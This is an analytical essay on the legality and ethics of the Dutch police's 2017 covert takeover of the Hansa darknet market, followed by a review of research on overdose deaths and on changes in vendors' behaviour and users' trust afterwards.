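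The scale is more troubling. A prosecutor's order has to describe the foreseeable offences, which is manageable if an officer will be driving a smuggler's van. On Hansa, the police helped with about 27,000 purchases by people whose names they mostly did not know. The prosecutor could describe the type of offence in advance but not the individual sales, so the order controlled officers' actions much less than it would in an ordinary case.

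### Who approved it, and what the police had to record

A prosecutor ordered the infiltration, and Dutch law did not require a judge's approval. The prosecution service's internal Central Review Committee (CTC) advises on planned infiltrations. When Europol referred to "Dutch judicial authorisation" in 2017, it may have meant only the prosecutor's order, because prosecutors in the Netherlands count as members of the judiciary.

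Oerlemans and van Wegberg point out that the European Court of Human Rights prefers a judge to be involved in undercover operations, citing its rulings against Russia in 2010, Germany in 2014 and Georgia in 2018. The court does not require one, and a country can satisfy it with other safeguards. But the CTC belongs to the same organisation as the prosecutor who wants the operation, and Oerlemans and van Wegberg note that a prosecutor's order is enough even for an operation as large as this one.

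Records partly make up for this, because a court can use them to check afterwards what officers did. Dutch officers must write official reports on the offences they discover and on their own investigative work. The 2014 instruction also covers written accounts, data management and notification. Moving the site to Dutch servers allowed police and prosecutors to monitor every trade, according to DutchNews.nl (2017). The record of a trade would have included the product, the vendor's and buyer's nicknames, the price and, if the police could read it, the delivery address.

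WIRED reported that Dutch law also required the police to pass each transaction to Europol. The general duty to write reports does not explain this, since those reports go into a file for the Dutch prosecutor. The requirement may have been a condition of the prosecutor's order, which would have made sense because most of the buyers were abroad and only foreign police could stop their parcels.

Notifying users was less practical. Under Article 126bb, a prosecutor must tell people in writing that police have used a special power against them, once telling them would no longer harm the investigation. The duty lapses if delivering the notice is not reasonably possible. The police had only a nickname for most of Hansa's 420,000 accounts, but they could have written to the roughly 500 buyers with Dutch addresses.

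### Entrapment

Article 126h also forbids an infiltrator to lead people to commit offences they did not already intend. Lawyers call this the Tallon criterion, after the defendant in a 1979 Supreme Court case. An officer who asks a cannabis dealer for cannabis is asking for something the dealer already intended to sell, but an officer who persuades him to find heroin, which he has never sold, has probably broken the rule.

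The Rotterdam court applied this test to Hansa's buyers and vendors. It reasoned that the police had secretly taken over the market and kept it running as before, and it saw no sign that they had led anyone to commit an offence that person had not already intended. People had come to a hidden site to trade drugs, and it would have been open to them whoever was running it.

Besides keeping the site open, the police admitted new vendors and offered a discount. The court decided that neither was entrapment, because the people concerned already intended to deal drugs on this particular hidden website.

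This argument is convincing for the new vendors. To open a shop on Hansa, a vendor needed Tor, a bitcoin wallet, a PGP key and a supply of drugs, and people don't acquire all of these just because a site is accepting vendors. Many newcomers had also been selling on AlphaBay. The discount is less clear-cut, because a lower price can lead people who had already decided to trade to trade more. But the Tallon criterion concerns the kind of offence a person intended, so a vendor who planned to sell 50 parcels of MDMA and sold 60 because of a discount would have difficulty showing that the police had led him to a different crime.

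The court found no entrapment, so it did not exclude the Hansa evidence on that ground, and it convicted the vendor. It convicted his two co-defendants in separate judgments dated the following day. These judgments come from a single district court, so other Dutch courts are free to disagree.

The ruling dealt with only part of the operation:

| What the police did | Rule that applies | What the Rotterdam court decided |
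|---|---|---|
| Took over the servers and acted as administrators | Infiltration (Article 126h) | The power covered it |
| Made test purchases | Infiltration | The power covered it |
| Admitted new vendors and offered a discount | Tallon criterion | No entrapment |
| Let parcels reach buyers | Duty to seize (Article 126ff) | The defence did not raise it |
| Saved passwords and readable messages | Infiltration, or possibly interception | No decision reported |
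| Gave vendors a spreadsheet that revealed their IP addresses | Infiltration, or possibly hacking | No decision reported |

### The drugs that the police let through

After the cocaine scandal, lawmakers also restricted the practice of letting drugs pass. Under Article 126ff, if officers learn the location of dangerous illegal goods through a special power, they must use their powers to seize them. They may delay the seizure for the sake of the investigation if they intend to seize the goods later. They may forgo it entirely only if a prosecutor orders this in writing because of a weighty investigative interest, and the board that heads the prosecution service agrees beforehand.

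The duty to seize drugs depends on knowing where they are, so it did not apply equally to every order on Hansa. If a buyer let the site encrypt the delivery address, the police could read it and could, for example, ask the courier to stop a parcel going to Utrecht. If the buyer had encrypted the address before entering it, the police might know that a vendor had sold five grams of MDMA, but they could not seize the drugs because they did not know where they were or where they would arrive.

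The police seem to have tried to comply with the law by working with couriers to intercept parcels sent to buyers in the Netherlands. They sent the addresses of buyers abroad to Europol. Dutch officers have no power to seize parcels in other countries, so this may have been all they could do once a parcel had left the Netherlands.

Letting parcels leave the Netherlands for buyers abroad is harder to defend. The police had added a box to the site where vendors could enter tracking numbers, and an officer with a tracking number could presumably have had the parcel stopped in the Dutch post before it crossed the border. The police also obtained the coordinates of more than 50 dealers, some of whom may have kept their stock at those locations in the Netherlands. Delaying the arrest of such a dealer was lawful if the police meant to seize the stock later, but they would lose any parcel he posted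 in the meantime unless they could intercept it.

The prosecution may have had an order that allowed these parcels through, though Oerlemans and van Wegberg mention none. They found it striking that the Rotterdam defence did not raise the matter, one of the obvious arguments they say the lawyers missed. A court considering it would have had to ask how many parcels the police could have located and whether anyone had approved letting them through.

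The argument might not have helped the vendor. When an investigator breaks a procedural rule, Dutch courts ask whether the rule protects the defendant. The duty to seize drugs mainly protects the people who might take them, so a judge could well have decided that the vendor had no right to complain about the police's failure to do so. The moral objection to letting the drugs through does not depend on who can complain in court.

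### Passwords, messages and the spreadsheet

The defence also failed to argue that the police needed other powers besides infiltration, according to Oerlemans and van Wegberg. They do not say which powers, but interception is an obvious candidate. Dutch police normally need an investigating judge's permission to record other people's private communications, which infiltration does not require. The police changed Hansa so that it saved messages between buyers and vendors before encrypting them.

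The prosecution could answer that the police were running the service, that users had sent the messages to the police's server, and that an infiltrator is allowed to remember what people tell him. But buyers addressed their messages to vendors, not to the administrator, and a buyer who ticked the encryption box clearly did not want the administrator to read the message. This objection seems stronger than entrapment because it concerns people's private messages and whether a judge should have approved the method beforehand.

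If opening the spreadsheet meant that the police had entered a vendor's computer, they could not have relied in 2017 on the hacking power in Article 126nba, which took effect in March 2019. That power allows police to enter a suspect's computer secretly, for example to find out who is using it or where it is, with permission from an investigating judge. The detailed rules were still unfinished a year after the Hansa operation. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, gave its opinion on them on 26 July 2018, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerpbesluit onderzoek in een geautomatiseerd werk* (2019).

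Arguably it was hacking, because the police tricked vendors into opening a file designed to secretly reveal an address they had used Tor to conceal. Locating users is one of the purposes for which lawmakers later created Article 126nba. Dutch police also need an act of parliament to authorize intrusive methods, as the Rechtbank Noord-Nederland, a district court, explained in a case about civilian infiltrators.

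On the other hand, the file only made Excel request an image from a web address, as many email programs do when someone opens a newsletter. The police did not gain access to anything on the computer, install software or get past a password. This is closer to deceiving someone into giving away his address than to breaking into his computer, and deception is a normal part of infiltration. Using the file was therefore probably not hacking, though a cautious prosecutor would have described it in the infiltration order.

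Dutch police had used more intrusive software before the new power existed. In a note on a judgment of the Amsterdam District Court, Oerlemans discusses the case of Aydin C., who blackmailed people through their webcams. Police used software to gather evidence from his computer, and in 2017 the court convicted him of offences against 34 girls and one man. The case shows that a conviction was possible with evidence from such software before 2019, but it does not settle the status of the spreadsheet.

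Taking over accounts on Dream Market would be harder to justify. If the police tried Hansa passwords there and logged in, as seems likely, they used other people's credentials to enter a server they did not control. Oerlemans and van Wegberg suggest that police who secretly take over an account might rely on the hacking power or on a network search, in which officers searching a place also examine computers connected to it. The hacking power was not yet available in July 2017. A network search might have been available, but only if officers had started from a place they were lawfully searching.

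### Users in other countries

Police need another state's consent to investigate on its territory. This rule caused little difficulty over the servers, since German and Lithuanian authorities both helped the Dutch. After the move to the Netherlands, most of the data also reached the police without any action abroad, because users sent it to a server there themselves. For example, a buyer in Ohio sent his address to the Netherlands when he typed it into Hansa.

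The spreadsheet is different because it made a computer in another country send a signal that identified its user. The police could hardly have asked that country for permission, since they did not know which country it was until the signal arrived. Oerlemans and van Wegberg write that one can argue, up to a point, for investigating without consent when police cannot determine a location with reasonable effort. The Dutch authorities use the same reasoning for the hacking power. The argument no longer applies once the police learn the country from the IP address, and they must then ask for legal assistance or pass on the information.

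Oerlemans and van Wegberg explain that a suspect cannot use a violation of sovereignty to get evidence excluded or a sentence reduced, because sovereignty protects states. The affected state could complain through diplomatic channels.

Dutch courts are similarly reluctant to examine what foreign police have done. Under a Supreme Court ruling, Hoge Raad (2023), they generally assume that foreign investigators followed their own country's law, but still make sure that using the evidence leaves the trial fair. A Hansa defendant who challenged the work in the Lithuanian data centre would therefore probably have failed if the Lithuanian authorities had been responsible for it. Courts elsewhere that receive Hansa data apply their own rules and may be less trusting.

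### What happens when police break the rules

Even a successful objection might have had little effect. Article 359a lets a Dutch court respond to a breach in the investigation by reducing the sentence, excluding evidence or ending the prosecution, but the court can also note the breach without imposing any consequence. Two years after its Hansa ruling, the Rotterdam court did this in a case against Ennetcom, a seller of encrypted phones. The defence objected, among other things, to how investigators had obtained the company's data in Canada and decrypted its customers' messages. In Rechtbank Rotterdam (2021), the court found that prosecutors should have asked a judge before using the bulk data on users, but it imposed no consequence and convicted the company of taking part in a criminal organisation, forgery and habitual money laundering.

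That case is the best guide to what would happen if a court decided that the police had needed a judge's approval to save Hansa's messages. The vendor might still have gone to prison, even though the police had broken the law. When a breach of defence rights falls outside Article 359a, a court will stop the prosecution altogether only if the defendant shows that a fair trial is no longer possible. The Supreme Court confirmed in October 2024 that this happens only in exceptional cases, as Rechtbank Overijssel (2024) noted when it rejected such a claim in an unrelated case.

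Most of Hansa's users will never stand trial, so no court will review whether the police acted lawfully towards them. For example, a buyer who received a home visit in 2018 and was never charged had no trial in which to object to how police had found his address. Oerlemans and van Wegberg think this gap deserves further study.

### The same facts in the United States and Germany

American federal courts would ask a similar question about entrapment. The defendant must first show that the government induced the crime, and prosecutors must then prove that he was already inclined to commit it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had ordered child abuse material after undercover agents had sent him letters for more than two years. Hansa's users had found the market themselves, so this defence would probably fail. They could also claim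 that the government's conduct was too outrageous for a fair prosecution, but American judges rarely accept this argument, and most rejected it when the FBI ran the child abuse forum Playpen.

Entrapment can have more serious consequences in Germany. German courts used to reduce the sentence when police had provoked an offence, until the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Furcht v. Germany* (2014) that this was not enough. The following year, the Federal Court of Justice ended a prosecution because police had provoked the offence. A Hansa vendor would still have to show that the police had provoked him, which would be as difficult as in Rotterdam. The greater problem for German police would be their own part in the trade, because German law gives undercover officers no general permission to commit crimes. They would have needed another legal basis for running a drug market.

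## The ethics of letting the trade continue

Buyers placed about 27,000 orders on Hansa during the 27 days when the Dutch police fully controlled it. Police and couriers stopped hundreds of parcels, so most of the others presumably arrived. The drugs on sale included cocaine, MDMA, heroin and, until the last few days, fentanyl, an opioid that can kill in very small amounts. The Rotterdam court accepted that the police had the power to run the market, but that does not settle whether they were right to do so.

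### "They would have taken place anyway"

Gert Ras, the head of the NHTCU, defended the sales to WIRED by saying that they "would have taken place anyway, but on a different market." This is a claim about what would have happened if the police had simply closed Hansa on 20 June.

The claim is strong for the first two weeks, when AlphaBay, the largest market, was still open. A buyer who found Hansa closed could have opened an account there the same evening and chosen from about ten times as many drug listings. Earlier takedowns reduced trade for a few weeks, so closing Hansa would probably have prevented some sales during this period, but not many.

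The claim is weaker after 5 July, when the FBI closed AlphaBay, because the different market Ras had in mind was now harder to find. The police had planned for this. They were also running Hansa well, which gave AlphaBay's users a reason to choose it and keep buying.

Forum comments from late July, after both markets had closed, suggest what users would have done without Hansa. Bradley and Stringhini found that users struggled to agree on a replacement, as they considered Dream Market unreliable because it kept going offline and thought the other markets had too few vendors. In about 85% of the comments that stated a decision, the writer planned to keep trading, though often only in small amounts and directly with vendors they already trusted. Ras was therefore probably right about most buyers. But some said they would stop and others planned to buy less, so a closure would have prevented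 part of the trade.

*Does Shutting Down Dark Web Markets Kill People?* (Stanley, 2026) cites an estimate by the analysis company Chainalysis that bitcoin flows to darknet markets fell by about 60% immediately after the two closures. If the closed markets' sales would have happened anyway, flows should not have fallen so far. But neither this figure nor the forum comments show the effect of an ordinary closure, because users had just learned that police had been running Hansa, which frightened some of them more than a closure alone would have.

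The police may have attracted fairly few additional sales. If the total of 27,000 orders is right, Hansa averaged 1,000 a day during the operation, its usual rate, so AlphaBay's users registered in large numbers but added few orders. DutchNews.nl reported a police statement that transactions had risen from 1,000 to 8,000 after AlphaBay closed. If these were daily figures, one week at the higher rate would have produced 56,000 orders, about twice the total for the whole operation. Someone probably confused orders with registrations, which did increase eightfold.

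Even where Ras's claim is true, it is not enough to justify the sales. A vendor could also say that another vendor would have sold Anna her MDMA if he had not, and no court would acquit him for it. Unlike the vendor, the police were trying to identify offenders and damage the trade. Ras's argument makes the harm from the operation look smaller, but its benefits still had to outweigh the harm that remained.

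The Dutch had already debated letting drugs through, a practice the law largely forbids. In parliamentary questions about another case (Tweede Kamer, 2017), a member of the lower house recalled that police had lost track of consignments, that criminals had still made a lot of money, and that the practice had put the integrity of police work at risk. On Hansa, the police could not follow most parcels, and officers themselves released payments to vendors. Ras could answer that both would have happened on another market. That answer does not resolve the concern about integrity, because on another market the police would not have been holding the money.

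Reason compared the operation to Fast and Furious, in which a US agency allowed gun dealers to sell to people who were buying on behalf of others. The comparison is fair to the extent that both operations let illegal sales continue to catch more people. But a gun lasts for decades and can be used against someone who had no part in the sale, whereas most of the risk from a few grams of MDMA falls on the person who ordered it. The difference is smaller for large orders, which buyers probably intended to resell, though the police tried to trace these.

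The length of the operation also matters morally, because each extra day meant more drug sales. According to NL Times, the prosecutor Martijn Egberts said that after 27 days the authorities had gathered so much information that they "decided it was enough". Waiting for AlphaBay's users was a good reason to continue until early July. The final week is harder to justify, because registration was closed for part of it and the staged loss of photographs and the spreadsheet could have yielded most of their results within days.

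### The ban on fentanyl

The police removed only one drug from sale. Petra Haandrikman, the team leader, told KrebsOnSecurity that a moderator had started a discussion about fentanyl, and that her team "obviously also had our own opinion about it" and supported a ban. Bradley and Stringhini date the ban to 18 July, while Flashpoint's *Fentanyl Sales in the Deep & Dark Web* gives the 17th. By then, the police had allowed fentanyl sales for more than three weeks, and they closed the site two or three days later.

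An early ban on fentanyl would have carried some risk, since users might have wondered why the administrators had suddenly changed their policy. But Flashpoint reports that users had been discussing and petitioning for a ban for months before the takeover, and that another market had banned fentanyl in 2016. The police could have announced a ban in their first week and presented it as a response to those requests. Haandrikman's account does not explain why they waited for a moderator to raise the subject.

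Nobody has published the number of fentanyl orders on Hansa during those weeks. AlphaBay had around 4,100 fentanyl listings, according to Silicon Republic's *Dark web dragnet delivers destruction to AlphaBay and Hansa*, or about 1.6% of its drug listings. If fentanyl had the same share of Hansa's orders, buyers would have placed roughly 400 before the ban. This is only a guess, because listings do not show how much people buy and the two markets had different customers. Even a few hundred fentanyl orders would make the delay in banning the drug serious.

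The ban is difficult to reconcile with Ras's defence, because fentanyl buyers could go elsewhere as easily as cocaine buyers could. Isak Ladegaard, a sociologist at Boston College, made this point before the police operation became public, when he said in PYMNTS's *Dark Web Marketplace Hansa Bans Fentanyl Sales In Wake Of AlphaBay Takedown* that the ban was unlikely to reduce the trade. After Hansa closed, Flashpoint found 49 fentanyl products on one large market and nearly 1,000 search results for the drug on another. If allowing cocaine sales was justified because buyers could go elsewhere, allowing fentanyl sales was justified too. By supporting the ban, the police accepted either that they could prevent some sales or that they should not assist with certain sales even if buyers could go elsewhere.

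The police could better argue that they weighed each drug's danger against the value of watching its sale. An order for fentanyl is far more likely to kill someone than an order for cannabis, and investigators would have lost little information by banning one product. Watching fentanyl sales may also have been useful for a time, since Haandrikman mentioned several arrests connected with the drug. This argument would justify leaving cannabis and probably MDMA on sale. Heroin is much harder to justify because it also kills many users, and the police have not explained why they allowed its sale until the end.

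Some of Hansa's users also noticed the inconsistency of banning only fentanyl. In Bradley and Stringhini's sample, half of the comments on the ban opposed it, some calling it hypocritical. The other half supported it because fentanyl was dangerous and attracted the police, and some users thought the ban made Hansa less likely to be closed.

### Data on small buyers

The operation also affected people who had bought very little or had only registered, because the police kept data on them too. Supporters can reply that buyers knowingly broke the law, that officers needed delivery addresses to stop parcels, and that the authorities used the data sparingly, for example by concentrating home visits on suspected opioid buyers. Most forum contributors who discussed the matter expected police to pursue vendors and resellers and leave alone people who bought for themselves.

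This is a reasonable answer for addresses but a poor one for passwords. A buyer's password does not help anyone intercept a parcel, and it may open an email or bank account that has nothing to do with drugs. The police could have logged only vendors' passwords, which would have served the investigation nearly as well and spared most of the members whose passwords they recorded.

The Dutch police also gave up much of their control over the data's use when they passed it to forces abroad. A purchase that led to a police visit in Utrecht could lead to prison in a country with harsher drug laws. Police may also use such records years later. In Operation Hyperion, in late 2016, police in several countries contacted suspected darknet users by letter, by telephone and in person. Bradley and Stringhini found that many of the people who described these contacts on the forums said officers knew about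 purchases from before 2014. The most popular explanation was that the police had kept data from the closures of Silk Road and its successor.

### Deception by the police

Nicolas Christin, who studies darknet markets at Carnegie Mellon University, described the two closures to the Associated Press (2017) as "psychological warfare". Nearly all the forum contributors who discussed the operation's legitimacy considered it illegitimate, and many called it hypocritical for police to help people sell drugs. Their obvious interest in condemning the operation does not invalidate their criticism.

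Deception is normal in undercover work. Brian Krebs of KrebsOnSecurity told a critical reader that most investigations that put offenders in jail use informants or officers posing as members of the group. Someone who uses an invented name to buy drugs from a stranger also has little claim to honesty from the site's administrator. The police's lies about who ran Hansa were therefore no worse than those an undercover officer tells in an ordinary drug case.

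The changes to the site's protections are more troubling, because people relied on them for their safety and money. Users chose Hansa for multisig, which the police disabled, and some forum contributors reported losing funds in both closures. The police also deceived the four moderators, who unknowingly worked for them for a month. According to the DEA, the takeover led investigators to identify moderators. The moderators had taken the job before the police arrived, but they committed some of the offences that could be used against them while following officers' instructions.

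Recruiting customers would have been worse than letting the trade continue. Reason noted that several Reddit users had recommended Hansa the day after AlphaBay disappeared, and suggested that some might have been moderators or vendors who were already cooperating with the police. It offered no evidence, and Hansa's reputation is enough to explain the posts.

### Overdoses and street dealers

Some critics objected to the closure itself. On the day it happened, a KrebsOnSecurity reader predicted that buyers would turn to street dealers and overdose because they would no longer know the quality or purity of their drugs. Reviews give darknet vendors a reason to describe a product accurately and keep its strength consistent. Forum contributors also mentioned withdrawal among people who had lost their supply.

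If this is right, the sales that the police allowed are easier to defend, since buyers on Hansa got safer drugs than they would have found on the street. A critic who condemns the police both for keeping Hansa open and for closing it has to explain which would have been safer for its users. The critic could consistently argue that the police should have closed the site openly, because the secret takeover made people distrust every other market and left the street as the obvious alternative.

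The DEA attributed multiple overdose deaths in the United States to drugs bought on AlphaBay. However, Reason magazine counted only two in the Justice Department's announcement and noted that fewer than 1% of AlphaBay's vendors advertised heroin or fentanyl.

Stanley tried to measure whether the July 2017 closures increased overdose deaths. His paper, which has not gone through peer review, uses US figures from January 2015 to December 2019 and a method called interrupted time series. It fits one straight line to the deaths before July 2017 and another to the deaths afterwards, using the equation

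deaths = a + b × t + c × P + d × (t × P)

Here t is the number of months since the start of the data, and P is 0 before July 2017 and 1 from then on. If the closures drove people to more dangerous drugs, deaths should jump in July 2017 or start rising faster, which would make d positive.

Stanley found the opposite for synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl. The annual death toll had been growing by 677 each month before the closures and grew by 290 each month afterwards, so d was −387. He did not conclude that the closures saved lives, because he got similar results when he assumed other closure dates. The slowdown was larger for January 2018, with d at −435. Among the 30 states with enough data, the slowdown was greatest for July 2017 in only six, and in eight states deaths began to rise faster. The epidemic was probably slowing for other reasons.

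The paper also reports a "level change" of +14,822 synthetic opioid deaths. This is the gap between the two lines at month 0, before the data begin, not the number of people killed by the closures. In July 2017, which is month 31, the gap is 14,822 − 387 × 31, or about 2,825. That is still too large to be a sudden effect of the closures, since Stanley's trend line implies only about 2,000 synthetic opioid deaths a month at the time. The gap more likely appears because deaths had been accelerating before July 2017, which a straight line fits badly.

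The data are also too coarse to detect a modest effect. Each monthly figure is the total for the previous 12 months, so the one for July 2017 consists mostly of deaths from before the closures. If 100 additional people died that August, the 12-month total would rise from about 24,000 to 24,100 and stay higher for a year. Nobody could detect that 0.4% change in a total already growing by hundreds a month.

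One of the paper's reasons for expecting harm is also wrong. Stanley writes that AlphaBay banned fentanyl, but the US Justice Department counted 122 vendors advertising it there, according to KrebsOnSecurity. The mistake does not affect the death figures, but it weakens the idea that closing AlphaBay deprived its users of a fentanyl-free supply.

The paper therefore gives no good reason to think the closures caused a large rise in American deaths, though it cannot rule out a small one. Stanley also summarises a study of street crime, Zambiasi (2022), which found that marijuana-related crime rose for 18 days after darknet markets closed, while violent crime and other drug offences did not change. Some cannabis buyers may have gone to street dealers for a couple of weeks, but the result gives no sign of a similar move among opioid users.

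None of this research covers the people who bought drugs on Hansa while the police ran it. Dutch authorities could have compared the roughly 500 Dutch delivery addresses with records of overdoses and deaths, but no published account mentions such a check.

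## Changes in vendors' behaviour and users' trust

The Dutch police intended the takeover to damage trust in darknet markets. Such damage would have given vendors reason to abandon names the police knew, and buyers reason to be wary of strangers. Researchers have looked for both changes, mostly on Dream Market, where many users went next.

The closures of AlphaBay and Hansa happened 15 days apart and affected many of the same people, so researchers can compare what happened after each. But the FBI did not at first announce that it had shut down AlphaBay, so the comparison is between an unexplained disappearance and a widely publicised police operation. An ordinary takedown announced at a press conference might also have frightened users.

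### Vendors who moved to Dream Market

Van Wegberg and Verburgh had saved daily copies of Dream Market's discussion forum since January 2014. Each member's page gave a registration date and showed whether the member was a vendor. About 20 people a day joined the forum in the first half of 2017. From July, more than 60 a day joined, and on some days as many as 180.

The researchers searched Grams, a search engine for darknet markets, for each of the 220 vendors who joined between 1 July and 1 September. Grams connected accounts that shared a nickname or a PGP key, so it could find a vendor's older account under another name if the key was the same. It found earlier accounts on AlphaBay, Hansa or both for 131 of the 220.

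| Earlier market | Share of the 220 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaBay only | 50% | 110 |
| Hansa only | 2% | 4 |
| Both | 8% | 17 |
| No known past | 40% | 89 |

The paper's text gives the share of vendors from AlphaBay as 40%, but its chart gives 50%, and only the chart fits the total of 131 vendors with a known past. With 40% from AlphaBay, 2% from Hansa and 8% from both, the total would be only 110. *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, a shorter version of the research from August 2017 by van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues, also gives 50% for AlphaBay and 40% for vendors without a past.

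Of the 131 vendors with a known past, 66% took no noticeable step to hide it. Another 20% changed only their PGP key, 8% changed only their username, and 6% changed both.

The August 2017 version reports that 54% did nothing, a figure the press repeated, but this seems to be a counting error. That version covers 117 vendors with a known past and reports that 26% changed their key, 14% changed their username and 6% did both. If the 26% and the 14% already include the 6%, then 20% changed only their key, 8% changed only their username and 66% did nothing, exactly as in the later paper. Van Wegberg and colleagues counted 47 changes, which supports this explanation because 26% and 14% of 117 add up to 47 without the 6%.

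About two-thirds of the vendors traceable through Grams reopened on Dream under the same name and PGP key. Many had come from AlphaBay in the first half of July, before they could have known that police had closed it or were running Hansa, so they had little reason to hide.

Some of the apparent changes may have been the work of impostors rather than precautions by vendors. A familiar nickname with a new key could belong to someone trying to profit from a vendor's reputation, and Bradley and Stringhini found forum users complaining about people who impersonated AlphaBay vendors. Grams matched accounts by nickname as well as by key, so its matches could not distinguish an impostor from a cautious vendor.

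### Why so few came from Hansa

Van Wegberg and Verburgh concluded that they were seeing "the first signs of a game-changing police intervention". They based this partly on the low number of vendors who had come from Hansa alone. After an ordinary takedown, vendors move to another market, but here hardly any seemed to have done so.

Hansa's smaller size explains much of this difference. AlphaBay had about nine times as many listings, so if vendors from both markets had moved at the same rate, the 110 from AlphaBay alone would correspond to about 12 from Hansa alone. The actual figure was four, but it excludes anyone who had also sold on AlphaBay. That leaves out vendors who moved from AlphaBay to Hansa in July and then to Dream, whom the police had hoped to attract.

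If the 17 vendors who had used both markets count towards each, about 127 of the newcomers to Dream had sold on AlphaBay and about 21 on Hansa. That is one Hansa vendor for every six from AlphaBay, more than Hansa's size would suggest. Some of the 17 may have joined Dream while Hansa was still open, so they may not all have been leaving Hansa. But the count does not show that Hansa's vendors were especially reluctant to move.

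Some Hansa vendors also did not need to register on Dream because they already sold there. These apparently included the owners of the 14 accounts with altered PGP keys. Those 14 alone outnumber the vendors who registered on Dream after selling only on Hansa.

Another difficulty is that the registration dates come from Dream's forum. Grams showed that all 220 vendors were active on the market, but a vendor who had sold there for a year and joined the forum in July to follow the news would still have counted as a newcomer. Vendors who never joined the forum are missing.

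Other Hansa vendors may have stopped selling. This would be a success for the police, but it would not necessarily show that the takeover worked better than an ordinary closure, since Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that many dealers also retired after the ordinary closures of Operation Onymous.

### New vendors, or old ones with new names

The 89 vendors without a known past are better evidence that behaviour changed. Their number grew after about 22 July, while arrivals from AlphaBay levelled off in the last week of the month. Van Wegberg and colleagues also found that no vendors registered on 22 and 23 July, immediately after the police announcement. Username changes among the traceable vendors stopped increasing at about the same time.

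Van Wegberg and Verburgh infer that vendors had taken the more drastic step of starting again with a new name and a new key. Grams could not have matched these vendors to their earlier accounts, so they would have looked like beginners. The researchers identified a handful who had changed both but registered the new key with their old email address. Others who made the same change more carefully would be among the 89.

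But some of the 89 must have been real beginners, since people start selling drugs online every month. Van Wegberg acknowledged in an interview for The Next Web's *Study* (2017) that his team strongly suspected the unknown vendors were old ones starting over but could not prove it. The researchers also did not report how many unknown vendors joined Dream in an ordinary month. The 89 in July and August would be close to normal if the usual number was 40, but would show a clear change if it was five.

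The closures could have attracted beginners. Dream had gained thousands of users and lost its two main competitors, so it was a good time to open a shop there. The police announcement was also international news, and Van Wegberg and Verburgh cite research by the sociologist Isak Ladegaard that linked news coverage of the Silk Road cases to higher sales on other markets. An increase in unknown vendors just after 20 July would fit either explanation.

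About 45 of the traceable vendors changed their name, their key or both. The share of all 220 vendors who took any precaution is between about 20%, if all 89 unknown vendors were beginners, and about 61%, if all 89 were old vendors under new identities. The published data are not enough to narrow this range much.

The study also ended six weeks after Hansa's closure, so it cannot show whether the unknown vendors succeeded, gave up or later returned to their old names. Van Wegberg told The Next Web that his team planned to compare the writing of new vendors with that of old accounts, which could distinguish beginners from existing vendors using new names. Researchers cannot simply repeat the original searches, because Grams closed in December 2017.

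Given the timing, the takeover probably led some vendors to abandon their identities. The study covers only one market over two months and has no figure for the normal number of registrations, so it doesn't justify calling the takeover "game-changing".

### What starting over costs a vendor

Van Wegberg and Verburgh compare a vendor who starts over to a Michelin-starred restaurant that moves to another city and changes its name, website and phone number. In the August 2017 version, van Wegberg and colleagues predicted that such a vendor's business "will implode".

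In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021) studied a similar loss of ratings on markets other than Hansa, AlphaBay and Dream. After Evolution's exit scam in 2015, its vendors could continue on Agora, the only other large market at the time, but they had to open new accounts and lost their ratings. Because the vendors had not chosen to move, the researchers could measure how losing a rating affected a good vendor's prices.

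The researchers used PGP keys to follow vendors from one market to the other, and looked at cannabis, cocaine and amphetamine. They compared the price of each item with what the same vendor had previously charged for the same quantity of the same drug. They also accounted for weekly price changes across all vendors, to remove changes unrelated to the move, such as a general shift in demand.

Before the move, these vendors typically had ratings of 99.5 or more out of 100. In their first month on Agora, the most common ratings were 93 to 93.5, which put a vendor in the bottom 15%. Nearly every surviving vendor on such markets has an excellent rating, so buyers notice even small differences.

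The vendors gradually lowered their prices, by up to 9% on average after seven to nine weeks. Cocaine prices fell more, by about 13%, which would bring these vendors' average price from $86 a gram before the move to about $75. Prices recovered after 12 to 13 weeks, about as long as a newcomer needs to build up a high rating.

Eschenbaum and Liebert estimate that the average vendor lost $4,800 in revenue over those three months, with cocaine sellers losing about $7,000 and cannabis sellers $1,500. These amounts depend on estimates of how much each vendor sold, because Agora published only broad ranges. Counting each review as one sale gives an average loss of $2,900, which is probably too low because not every buyer leaves a review.

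A vendor who changed both name and PGP key to disappear after the Hansa operation would probably have lost more than the Evolution vendors, who kept their keys and could still prove to old customers who they were. Such a vendor would have had to give up old customers or tell them about the new identity and risk telling the police as well. Vendors who moved openly to Dream also had to earn new ratings there, so the additional loss from changing identity was recognition by old customers, which the Evolution study did not measure.

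The study may also overstate how much an average vendor lost. Only about a tenth of Evolution's vendors moved to Agora, and they were among the best rated. A vendor with a mediocre record had less to lose and might have welcomed a new start.

Even so, a price cut of about 9% that disappears within three months is far from an implosion. An established vendor who feared several years in prison might well have accepted it in exchange for a new name. But a new name would not have helped vendors whose homes or IP addresses the police had found. It was most useful to vendors whose sales records the police had but whom they had not yet identified.

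### The value of a good reputation as a measure of distrust

Prices give a clue to trust, which can't be observed directly. Buyers who believe that nearly every vendor is reliable have little reason to pay extra for a well-known one. If they become suspicious, they may pay more for a vendor with a long record, or buy from a newcomer only at a discount. So if the financial advantage of a good reputation grows, trust has probably fallen. Chua (2021) used this advantage to measure distrust on Dream Market in *Measuring the Deterioration of Trust on the Dark Web*.

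The following invented prices for a gram of cannabis show how this works:

| Period | Newcomer | Established vendor | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AlphaBay closes | $10 | $11 | $1 |
| Between the two closures | $12 | $13 | $1 |
| After Hansa closes | $9 | $12 | $3 |

After AlphaBay closes, prices rise by $2 for both the established vendor and the newcomer, perhaps because buyers have fewer vendors to choose from. Since the rise is equal, buyers don't seem to be any more suspicious of newcomers than before. After Hansa closes, the established vendor can charge $3 more than the newcomer, which is a sign of distrust that average prices alone would not have revealed.

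With thousands of prices, a researcher can estimate these changes with a regression, which finds the equation that fits the data best. A simplified version would be

price = a + b × R + c × A + d × H + e × (R × A) + f × (R × H)

R is 1 for an established vendor and 0 for a newcomer. A is 1 between the two closures and 0 otherwise, and H is 1 after Hansa's closure and 0 before. In the example, a is the newcomer's original price of $10, and b is the original advantage of $1. The general price changes are c = 2 and d = −1. The change in the advantage is e = 0 after AlphaBay's closure and f = 2 after Hansa's. A real analysis would also have to compare similar listings, because vendors usually charge less per gram for larger bags.

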